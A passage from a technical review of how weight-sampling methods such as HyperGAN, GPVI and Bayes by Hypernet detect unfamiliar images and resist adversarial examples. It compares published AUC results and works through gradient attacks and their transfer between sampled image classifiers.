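This result limits both the criticism and the remedy. The ReLU network was uncertain about clothing on this test, even though theory doesn't guarantee that it would be. The theory shows that disagreement on unfamiliar inputs isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often disagreement occurs in practice.

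Another approach is to choose how the functions should behave and search for a prior over weights that produces that behaviour. The Ridgelet prior does this by matching a chosen Gaussian process, but only over a region of inputs specified beforehand. Outside that region, the functions can behave quite differently. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on examples of unfamiliar data, which also requires knowing roughly what that data will be.

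### When confidence far from the data is right

High uncertainty everywhere away from the data also has a drawback. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to noisy points from a sine curve. One used the RBF kernel and became uncertain outside the range of the data. The other used a kernel that allows only periodic functions, and it continued the wave in both directions with low uncertainty. The periodic kernel's mean squared error on test data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel.

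The periodic model shows almost no uncertainty about an input far outside the training range, but its prediction there is good. This is a failure if uncertainty is meant to flag any input unlike the training data, but not if it is meant to flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. D'Angelo and Henning see a general trade-off here. Good prior knowledge rules out functions, which helps a model generalize from limited data, but disagreement on unfamiliar inputs requires many different functions to remain possible.

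Izmailov and colleagues measured a related drawback on MNIST digits with random noise added. A fully connected network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo labelled 43.2% correctly, compared with 70.6% for a single conventionally trained network. The noise reaches pixels that were always black in training, and the sampled networks multiply it by random weights from the prior. The conventional network has weights near zero there, so the noise barely affects its output. The same spread among sampled networks that would help detect an unfamiliar object also causes errors on digits that a person could still read.

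Their solution is a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. In a convolutional network like HyperGAN's, this prior raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. In the linear example, it would make the variance of $w_2$ very small and remove most of the disagreement at $(0, c)$. Choosing this prior for its accuracy on altered images may therefore make entropy a weaker warning of unfamiliar ones.

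### Replies and a deeper objection

The best defence of Bayesian methods is that they can still detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four from conventional networks, using at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding conventional ones. The linear example suggests a reason, since a small training set leaves more combinations of weights undetermined. But Izmailov and colleagues found that a small training set can also make a Bayesian network's labels less accurate than a conventional network's.

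Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the choice of prior isn't the only problem. Uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to is different from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network represented dogs much like cats, because telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. A detector based on these representations had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

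That test used a single network, but the reasoning carries over to sampled ones. If every network learns from the training data to separate cats from vehicles by fur and ears, they will all call a dog a cat. More varied weights would help only if some of the networks relied on different features. Li and colleagues argue that neither ensembles nor Bayesian methods solve the problem. They make the same criticism of outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a selected set of unfamiliar images. This is the most direct way to make a network uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, but it covers only the images someone thought to include.

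Test sets have the same limitation, since no collection of letters or clothing can represent everything that isn't a digit. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest searching for inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. When they tried this with the infinitely wide ReLU network, searching flat slices through the space of images, the images with the lowest uncertainty hardly looked like digits.

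## How well has the entropy signal detected unfamiliar images?

To use entropy as a warning, we choose a threshold and flag every image whose entropy is above it. A useful detector flags most unfamiliar images and few familiar ones, so a test has to measure how often it flags each kind. HyperGAN's published curves cover only unfamiliar images, which makes them hard to compare with other results.

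### Scoring a detector

Ratzlaff and Li use a cumulative plot, in which the curve gives the fraction of unfamiliar images with entropy at or below each value on the horizontal axis. If a method assigns high entropy to these images, its curve stays low until near the right-hand edge. But a method that assigns high entropy to all images, familiar or not, also produces such a curve.

Suppose method A gives three familiar images entropies of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1 nats, and three unfamiliar images 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Method B gives the familiar images 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the unfamiliar ones 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. B is the better detector, because any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 separates its two groups, while A's groups overlap. But a plot of the unfamiliar images alone would make A look much better, because its entropies for them are nearly three times as high.

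The AUC reflects this difference because it compares the entropy of each unfamiliar image with that of each familiar one. The unfamiliar image has the higher entropy in six of the nine pairs under Method A, an AUC of 67%, and in all nine under Method B, an AUC of 100%. A generator whose networks always gave every class equal probability would have the best possible cumulative plot but an AUC of 50%, no better than guessing.

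Researchers often add a more practical figure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, then measure the share of familiar images it wrongly flags.

In their results for Bayes by Hypernet, Pawlowski and colleagues use "AUC" to mean the area under the cumulative entropy plot, where lower is better on unfamiliar images. In all the other tests below, AUC has its usual meaning.

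### HyperGAN's curves

Ratzlaff and Li ran two tests comparing HyperGAN with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, Multiplicative Normalizing Flows and Adversarial Posterior Distillation, using 100 networks for each method. In the first, they trained on MNIST digits and measured entropy on notMNIST letters. In the second, they trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and measured entropy on the other five.

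HyperGAN had clearly higher entropy on the letters than any of the others, and Ratzlaff and Li report similar behaviour on the photographs. They conclude that HyperGAN separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones better. But the curves would look the same if HyperGAN were also more uncertain about familiar images, and they give no AUC that would settle the question.

The gap in the evidence may not matter much for the digits. Networks that label about 99% of digits correctly usually make very confident predictions on them, so high entropy on letters probably does separate the letters from the digits well. The gap is probably a bigger problem for the photographs. An ensemble of 100 HyperGAN networks mislabels about one in seven test images from the five classes it was trained on, so many familiar images probably have high entropy too.

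Ratzlaff and Li also looked at the letters with the lowest entropy, which could pass for handwritten digits, and they consider HyperGAN's confidence in them reasonable. If they are right, a perfect AUC on notMNIST isn't desirable, because it would require uncertainty about a letter that looks just like a 1.

### Bayes by Hypernet on digits and photographs

Pawlowski and colleagues ran the same two tests in 2017 and reported results for both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the letters, the area under the entropy plot was 0.48 for Bayes by Hypernet, 0.65 for a deep ensemble and 0.41 for Bayes by Backprop. This table converts their areas into average entropy, as a share of the maximum. The last column is the difference between the two averages for photographs, in percentage points.

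| Method | Digits (familiar) | Letters (unfamiliar) | Five trained classes (familiar) | Five other classes (unfamiliar) | Gap for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1% | 29% | 17% | 32% | 15 |
| Deep ensemble | 1% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Multiplicative Normalizing Flows | 1% | 42% | 18% | 38% | 20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1% | 42% | 54% | 65% | 11 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 3% | 52% | 32% | 49% | 17 |
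| Bayes by Backprop | 3% | 59% | 35% | 56% | 21 |

On digits, every method has near-zero entropy on familiar images, so ranking the methods by entropy on letters or by the gap gives the same order. On photographs, the two rankings differ. Dropout has the highest entropy on the unfamiliar classes and would rank first on a plot like Ratzlaff and Li's. But it has the smallest gap, because its entropy is also high on the familiar classes, where it mislabels 24.7% of images, compared with 10% to 14% for the other methods. The deep ensemble has the largest gap, though it is only fourth in entropy on the unfamiliar classes.

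An AUC also depends on how far individual images spread around the averages, so the gap between averages can't replace it. The gaps of 20, 21 and 22 points are too close to rank with confidence. But the table shows that entropy on unfamiliar photographs can be a poor guide to separation, and Ratzlaff and Li report only that entropy for their photograph test. The table also gives no sign that the weight generator separated the photographs better than the deep ensemble did.

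### Bayesian Hypernetworks and held-out digits

Krueger and colleagues report true AUCs for digit classifiers on five kinds of unfamiliar image. They scored each image by the highest probability in the averaged prediction, not by entropy, because this worked best of the several scores they tried.

| Unfamiliar images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
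| notMNIST letters | 81.12% | 97.78% | 90.07% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 94.92% | 95.87% | 94.89% |
| CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95.55% | 98.70% | 96.63% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.70% | 97.70% | 89.22% |
| Uniform noise | 96.99% | 98.90% | 98.97% |

The hypernetwork clearly beat the single network on letters but did no better on Omniglot. It did worse than dropout on every set except uniform noise, where the two were practically tied.

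Krueger and colleagues also left one digit out of training at a time and tried to detect it. Averaging their ten results gives an AUC of 93.5% for the single network, 95.1% for dropout, and 93.0% and 93.3% for two versions of the hypernetwork. Sampling from the hypernetwork therefore brought no overall benefit on this harder task. The hypernetwork did worst on the digit 4, with AUCs of 76% and 81%, while the single network and dropout both reached 89%. Many of the sampled networks probably made the same mistake of classifying 4s as 9s.

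They suggest that scores based on disagreement suit this task better. But using mutual information, one such score, raised dropout's average only from 95.1% to 95.4% and left the larger hypernetwork's at 93.3%.

### GPVI and the difficulty of CIFAR-10

Ratzlaff and colleagues tested GPVI in 2021 by training on six classes of a dataset and treating the other four as unfamiliar. They consider this generally harder than telling two datasets apart, because images from the same dataset are more alike. They left HyperGAN out of the comparison, although two of them had designed it.

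On MNIST, the AUC was 98.8% for GPVI and 97.2% for a deep ensemble. When a familiar image was paired with an unfamiliar one, GPVI wrongly gave the familiar image higher entropy in 1.2% of pairs and the ensemble in 2.8%, more than twice as often. SVGD, the method GPVI builds on, did as well, at 98.9%. Bayes by Backprop was joint last at 95.1%, although it had the highest entropy on letters in Pawlowski and colleagues' test.

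On CIFAR-10, GPVI had an AUC of 67.7% and the deep ensemble 65.2%. These results are weak. If the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 67.7% means their averages are only 0.65 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images would then catch 16% of unfamiliar ones with GPVI and 14% with the deep ensemble. Catching 95% of unfamiliar images with GPVI would mean also flagging 84% of familiar ones. On MNIST, under the same assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar digits would catch 94% of unfamiliar ones with GPVI and 85% with the ensemble.

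The CIFAR-10 ranking may also reflect how good the classifiers were, not how well their disagreement worked. Ratzlaff and colleagues report each method's accuracy after ordinary training on the dataset:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUC with four classes held out |
|---|---|---|
| SVGD | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| GPVI | 76.2% | 67.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 73.5% | 65.2% |
| Amortized SVGD | 71.1% | 63.6% |
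| Bayes by Backprop | 70.0% | 64.9% |

The more accurate methods generally have higher AUCs, and the deep ensemble's accuracy is suspiciously low. In Deutsch and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of ten separately trained LeNet classifiers, which are also small, reached 80.6% accuracy. If better training could have raised the deep ensemble's accuracy by several points, it might also have closed the gap in AUC.

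### What else differed between the tests

Tuning is a concern in the other comparisons too. Pawlowski and colleagues found that their versions of the older methods did better on MNIST than the paper introducing Multiplicative Normalizing Flows had reported. They concluded that reliable comparisons need more careful tuning. Ratzlaff and Li's standard ensembles started training with a step size of 0.01, ten times what Pawlowski and colleagues used for most of their methods, though Ratzlaff and Li reduced theirs during training.

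The small size of the target networks also limits what these tests can show. HyperGAN's CIFAR-10 classifier has fewer than 60,000 weights. Ratzlaff and colleagues describe it as much smaller than the best classifiers of the time, and chose it to avoid side effects from more complicated architectures. A weak classifier is unsure of many familiar images, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to pick out. Neither study shows whether the ranking of methods would hold with a strong classifier.

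The number of networks ranged from 10 in the GPVI tests to 100 in the HyperGAN and Bayes by Hypernet tests. Ratzlaff and colleagues limited every method to 10 because training more would have required too much computing for the deep ensemble and SVGD. That makes the comparison fairer, but it removes a generator's advantage of being able to produce many more networks.

The choice of unfamiliar images has a large effect, but not always in the expected direction. GPVI's AUC on held-out digits was higher than the Bayesian hypernetwork's on printed letters. Letters should be easier to separate from digits than other digits are, because a detector can use any difference between two datasets, such as stroke thickness. But GPVI used convolutional networks and Krueger and colleagues used fully connected ones on MNIST, so the architecture may account for much of the difference in AUC.

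### Small training sets

These results, from 2017 to 2021, don't show how this approach compares with newer ways of detecting unfamiliar images with a single network. Raina and Schmah made one of the more direct comparisons. They trained a Bayesian digit classifier with Bayes by Backprop on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 images and sampled 500 networks from it. They also trained a single conventional network of the same design. The unfamiliar images were clothing, Omniglot characters, Japanese characters and notMNIST letters.

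For each network, they calculated the entropy of its softmax output and several scores that use the logits directly. One of these scores compares an image's logits with those of the training images, and is high if the image is far from its nearest neighbours or about equally far from several classes. For the Bayesian classifier, they first averaged the logits over the sampled networks.

The table gives the average AUC over the four sets of unfamiliar images. The middle row comes from Raina and Schmah's summary, and the other two are averages of their separate results.

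| Training images | Single network, entropy | Single network, neighbour score | Bayesian, predictive entropy | Bayesian, neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 87.0% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 | 79.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Sampling many networks works much better than using a single network when both rely on entropy, but most of the advantage disappears when the single network uses the neighbour score instead. With entropy and 500 training images, the single network did worse than guessing, mainly because it was far more confident about Omniglot characters than about digits. With the neighbour score, it came within one point of the Bayesian classifier's predictive entropy at 500 images and was less than two points behind at 5,000. The Bayesian classifier also improved with the neighbour score, so the two approaches can work together.

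With only 500 training images, the single network also classified test digits less accurately than the Bayesian classifier (84.2% compared with 92.6%). So the comparison reflects both the effect of sampling and that of a prior that helps the network learn from few examples. Raina and Schmah did not test a deep ensemble, which would have helped separate the two effects.

Their CIFAR-10 results are much closer. Here both classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet and then learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, general scenes, textures and photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The single network's entropy had an average AUC of 90.5%, and the Bayesian classifier's predictive entropy had 91.2%. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the single network wrongly flagged 33.9% of familiar ones and the Bayesian classifier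 32.8%.

The best score on CIFAR-10 was the largest logit after averaging across the networks, with an AUC of 92.6% and a false-positive rate of 28.0%. This score still falls when the networks disagree. For example, if two networks each give one class a logit of 10 and the other a logit of 0, the largest average is 10 when they favour the same class and 5 when they favour different ones. The score is also low when all the networks give low logits to every class, which entropy can miss.

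### Disagreement or total entropy

In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 test, mutual information did much worse than predictive entropy, although in theory it is the better signal. Its AUC averaged 68.7% and was only 56.4% on textures. They attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information had nearly matched predictive entropy on digits, where they used a more flexible prior. The two tests also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the prior may not fully explain the gap.

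In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) tried to fix the signal by measuring disagreement between corrected logits instead of probabilities. On a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the three resulting scores often beat mutual information but only matched predictive entropy, a simpler measure of total uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) is another recent comparison, covering three measures of disagreement with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information detected unfamiliar images best. One of the other measures counts only whether the networks choose different labels, so it is zero whenever they agree, even if their confidence varies widely. The ranking may change with other kinds of unfamiliar data, according to the paper.

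*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) describes the highest probability in the averaged prediction as the standard score for ensembles. It finds mutual information more informative when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data and CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar data. The average mutual information of the paper's own ensemble was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for a deep ensemble. A plot of unfamiliar images alone would show only that the paper's ensemble had less mutual information than the deep ensemble.

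### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles remain a strong baseline. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether deep ensembles improve when each member is replaced by a small distribution of networks around its trained weights. They trained 30 networks for each combination of model and dataset, built ensembles of up to 20 members, and tried several ways of sampling around each member's weights.

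Sampling nearby weights improved the probabilities given to the correct answers on familiar data when starting from a single trained network, but usually worsened them with large ensembles. The ensembles with added sampling did perform slightly better on unfamiliar data, though often while doing worse on familiar data. Extra spread in the weights can make predictions less certain on both kinds of data, much as dropout did in the CIFAR-10 test of 2017. A generator that adds variety could have the same problem, so higher entropy on unfamiliar images is an improvement only if entropy on familiar images stays low.

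Much recent work avoids multiple networks altogether. A post-hoc detector takes one trained classifier, leaves its weights alone and calculates a warning score from its outputs or internal features. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to choose among detectors on a limited budget, traces this line of work from the top softmax probability to several newer scores. The energy score, for example, uses the logits $s_k$ as follows:

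$$\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 4, −6 and −6, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Both sets therefore have the same entropy, which is almost zero. The energy formula gives about 12 for the first set and 4 for the second, so it can flag an image that produces unusually low logits even when the prediction looks certain. Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, instead of using the final prediction.

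Researchers now combine such scores. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "ensemble" to mean several scores, not several classifiers, and claims better results than earlier post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combine an energy score with two others: how easily a small change to the image alters the prediction, and how consistent the prediction stays when they transform the image. They compared the combined score with 15 post-hoc baselines on four ImageNet-scale classifiers and found it competitive on standard tests.

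Both papers' main claims are about other post-hoc methods, so they don't show that a single network now detects unfamiliar images as well as a good deep ensemble. Raina and Schmah's results suggest that the difference can be small when the single network uses a good score or starts from pretrained weights. Sampling still helped a little in most of their comparisons, and an ensemble could also use the newer scores.

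Pretraining may matter more than either choice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits Fort and co-authors with showing in 2021 that strong pretrained features can improve detection dramatically, especially for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Raina and Schmah's single network, pretrained on ImageNet, had an AUC of 82.7% when CIFAR-100 supplied the unfamiliar images. GPVI's 67.7% came from a different and possibly harder test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. ImageNet also contains many kinds of everyday object, so a network pretrained on it may already have seen objects like those in the unfamiliar images.

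All these scores depend on the images researchers chose for the test. *SABRE* identifies a common assumption that a detector's success on a benchmark will carry over to real use. The digit 4 shows how that assumption can fail. Krueger and colleagues' hypernetwork had AUCs above 95% for several held-out digits, but its entropy would have been a far less reliable warning for a user whose only unfamiliar images were 4s.

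## Do adversarial examples made against some sampled networks fool the others?

Those tests used unfamiliar images from existing datasets, which nobody had altered to fool the classifier. Adversarial examples are a harder test because an attacker alters each image to fool particular networks. Ratzlaff and Li expect newly sampled networks to disagree about such images.

### How a gradient attack works

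The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes each pixel by a tenth of the full range. The effects of these changes on a classifier's output can add up. For example, a two-class classifier might compute a score by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. If it gives the right class of an image a probability of 95%, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ shifts the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, and the probability falls to 27%.

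Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, PGD brings it back to that limit. Ratzlaff and Li also restart the attack from random points within the allowed range. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because the best direction changes as the image changes. But PGD examples can rely on features of the attacked network that other networks don't share, so Ratzlaff and Li thought FGSM examples might transfer better.

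### Why networks share weaknesses

Suppose a second classifier also gives the right class a probability of 95%. Its weights are the same size as the first classifier's, but their signs match at only 75% of the pixels. At the other 25%, the attacker's changes raise the right class's score, so the attack has only half the effect it had on the first classifier. The probability falls to 73%, and the second classifier is still right. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the same attack would fool both.

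Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, explain that adversarial examples tend to transfer between two networks whose loss gradients point in similar directions, because a change that raises one loss tends to raise the other. They measure how closely the gradients align by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is 0.5. Networks trained on the same data probably have partly aligned gradients because they learn to use similar features of the images.

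Their method, Diversity Training, adds a penalty to the loss that is high when the networks' gradients are aligned:

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_a, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_b)\big)$$

The test used adversarial examples made against one ensemble of five networks to attack another ensemble of five. The two ensembles were trained separately on the same data, with the same architecture. The table gives the second ensemble's accuracy under FGSM and a ten-step version of it. The small and large changes to the images are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.03 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10.

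| Second ensemble | Unaltered images | Small change, 1 step | Small change, 10 steps | Large change, 1 step | Large change, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| MNIST, Diversity Training | 99.2% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 85.1% | 14.1% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Diversity Training | 82.4% | 45.3% | 51.4% | 14.7% | 5.6% |

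Training networks separately did little to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them on CIFAR-10, even though separately trained networks usually have very different weights. Making the networks' gradients less alike helped considerably against small changes to the input, but much less against large ones.

*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on the smoothness of the networks as well as the similarity of their gradients. Smoothness matters because a gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. If the loss curves sharply, two networks whose gradients differ at the original image may still be fooled by the same image a short distance away.

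HyperGAN's objective contains no term for gradient alignment, and networks with varied weights can still have aligned gradients. For example, rescaling whole layers can raise Ratzlaff and Li's measure of variety, but in a two-class network without bias terms, it doesn't change the direction of the loss gradient. An FGSM attack therefore produces the same image against the original network and the rescaled one.

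### HyperGAN's tests on MNIST

In the test where examples made against one generated network fooled 50% to 70% of 500 others, FGSM examples transferred better than PGD ones, though neither kind usually fooled all 500. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests on ordinary ensembles, however, ten-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks. They attacked five networks at once, which probably made the ten-step attack less able to exploit the peculiarities of any one network.

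In their main test, Ratzlaff and Li attacked ensembles of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 generated networks. They continued each attack until an image fooled the entire ensemble, then measured entropy on a fresh ensemble of the same size. For Monte Carlo dropout and the other sampling methods, they attacked a single network and measured entropy over 100 samples. They point out that this puts HyperGAN at a disadvantage, because its attacker learns more about the distribution of networks.

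The comparison with standard ensembles of five or ten separately trained networks may favour HyperGAN. Ratzlaff and Li mention fresh networks only for HyperGAN, so they seem to have scored each standard ensemble on images made against its own members. An attack that fools every member may leave little disagreement to measure. A fairer test would attack one standard ensemble and score another, as Kariyappa and Qureshi did.

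Ratzlaff and Li report higher entropy for HyperGAN than for the other methods on both FGSM and PGD examples. Their entropy curves don't show how often the fresh ensembles gave the right answer, or how many attacks an entropy threshold would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

They also tried the Boundary Attack, which sees only the classifier's chosen label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong, then reduces the alteration step by step while keeping the label wrong. Each call to the classifier tests one image. The values they report may be entropies in nats:

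| Networks | 100 calls | 500 calls | 1,000 calls | 2,000 calls | 5,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.72 |

The number of networks makes little difference up to 2,000 calls. At 5,000 calls, when the alterations are smallest, the largest ensemble has a modest advantage.

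If these are entropies, the attack itself partly explains why they are high. As the attack shrinks its alteration, the image approaches the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. There, the two most likely classes have equal probability, so neither can exceed 50% and the entropy is at least 0.69 nats. This is true of any classifier, including a single network. HyperGAN's values are well above 0.69, but the table includes no other method for comparison.

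### What partial transfer does to the answer

Suppose an adversarial example makes 60% of all the networks a generator can produce vote confidently for the same wrong class, while the other 40% vote confidently for the right one. The defender draws 100 networks and takes a majority vote. The number of wrong votes, $W$, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so

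$$P(W > 50) = \sum_{w=51}^{100} \binom{100}{w}\, 0.6^{w}\, 0.4^{100-w} \approx 0.97$$

The majority is wrong about 97% of the time. The entropy of the averaged prediction, however, is about 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The same calculation for other rates of transfer gives:

| Share of networks fooled | Chance that a majority of 100 is wrong | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 0.61 |
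| 40% | 2% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 97% | 0.67 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 0.61 |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 0.20 |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 0.06 |

Variety among the sampled networks can therefore help detect an attack even when the ensemble's answer is wrong. Ratzlaff and Li found that 50% to 70% of the networks were fooled. Over most of that range, the majority would usually be wrong, but the entropy would be far higher than for a clear digit. The user still can't tell from the entropy whether the majority is right, because the entropy is the same when 40% of the networks are fooled as when 60% are.

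Drawing more networks makes the vote less random, which helps only if most networks are right. If an adversarial example fools 60% of the networks the generator produces, a majority vote of 10 networks is wrong 63% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 is wrong almost always.

The calculation assumes that all the fooled networks predict the same wrong class. If 30% predicted one wrong class and 30% another, the right class would usually win with 40% of the votes, and the entropy would rise to 1.09 nats. FGSM and PGD, as Ratzlaff and Li used them, only push the image away from the right class, so different networks could predict different wrong classes. We would need to know which classes the fooled networks predicted to tell whether the ensemble still gives the right answer.

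### Is a large ensemble harder to attack?

Ratzlaff and Li observe that adversarial examples with small changes, such as $\epsilon = 0.01$, are hard to find for large ensembles. But an example made by attacking many networks at once should also be more likely to fool newly sampled ones.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theory of why. They compare the average loss on the $N$ attacked networks with the average over the whole distribution of networks:

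$$L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_n}(x), y), \qquad L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

The attacker maximizes $L_E$, but transfer depends on $L_P$. Let $x^*$ be the image with the highest $L_P$ within the allowed range. Yao and colleagues prove that an attacker who finds the maximum of $L_E$ falls short of $x^*$ by at most twice the largest gap between the two averages:

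$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(x) \leq 2\sup_{x'} \left|L_P(x') - L_E(x')\right|$$

This resembles ordinary training with the roles of images and networks reversed. The attacker fits an image to a sample of networks, and more networks reduce the risk of overfitting, just as more training images do for a classifier. Yao and colleagues also derive a bound in which the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the networks are independent.

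HyperGAN fits these assumptions unusually well. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the difficulty of transfer into the difficulty of fooling networks from the distribution the attacker samples and the difference between that distribution and the target's. This difference can be large when, for example, an attacker uses one architecture to fool another. It is zero in HyperGAN's main test, because the attacked and fresh networks are drawn independently from the same generator.

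A simple model reconciles this theory with Ratzlaff and Li's observation. Suppose each network's loss gradient at an image is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3. The individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another, as unrelated directions nearly are when an image has many pixels. Any two networks' gradients then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. The attacker averages the gradients of $N$ networks and moves the image a small distance in that direction. Per unit of distance, the average loss of the attacked networks rises by $\sqrt{1 + 9/N}$, and the loss of a network not used in the attack rises by $1/\sqrt{1 + 9/N}$.

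| Networks attacked | Rise in loss, attacked networks | Rise in loss, fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As an attack uses more sampled networks, it does less damage to those networks, so fooling them takes a larger change to the image. But an attack made with 1,000 networks does three times as much damage to a newly sampled network as an attack made with one, because averaging removes the weaknesses specific to each network and leaves the ones they share. An example that fools a large ensemble is therefore more likely to fool a newly sampled replacement.

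Ratzlaff and Li's criterion also makes large ensembles look more secure than they are. Their attack had to fool every network in the ensemble, so one resistant network could make it fail. An image that fools 99% of the generator's networks has a 37% chance of fooling all of 100 randomly drawn networks, but only about a 0.004% chance of fooling all of 1,000. In both cases, the majority would be wrong, with an entropy of about 0.06 nats. The change Ratzlaff and Li mention is also very small for MNIST. Even with a change ten times as large, Kariyappa and Qureshi's examples left an ordinary ensemble with at least 85.7% accuracy.

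Another possible explanation is that simple attacks work poorly against many networks at once. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradients of up to 30 image classifiers and found that they increasingly cancelled out, until the attack stopped making progress. Methods that reduce the conflict between gradients avoided the problem. The classifiers had many different architectures, so the conflict may be weaker among HyperGAN's networks, which share one architecture.

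Using a method that avoids the conflict, Liu and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of classifiers attacked, from 1 to 64, raised the success rate against unseen classifiers by about the same number of percentage points. They also proved that if the networks are drawn independently from one distribution, the attacker's image approaches the most transferable one as the number of networks attacked grows, provided that the image converges. Their own classifiers were not drawn this way, so they don't present the experiments as a direct test of the theorem.

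Yao and colleagues observed the same trend on a smaller scale. They trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and made adversarial examples against up to 18 of them at once to fool a larger network. Adding networks to the attack consistently raised its success rate.

Other researchers deliberately sample networks to make attacks stronger. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the best transferable example is approximately the one that minimizes the correct class's probability, averaged over the posterior over weights. Its attack estimates that average from sampled networks. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacks a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, and reports an average success rate on ImageNet about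 19 percentage points above earlier methods. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) uses the same number of networks at each step but changes which ones it uses, which improves transfer without extra computation. A weight generator would suit that approach because it can supply new networks at every step.

Greater variety doesn't necessarily make transfer harder either. For a squared-error loss, Yao and colleagues split the average loss into the loss of the average prediction and the variance of the predictions:

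$$L_P(x) = (\bar f(x) - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[f_\theta(x)\right]$$

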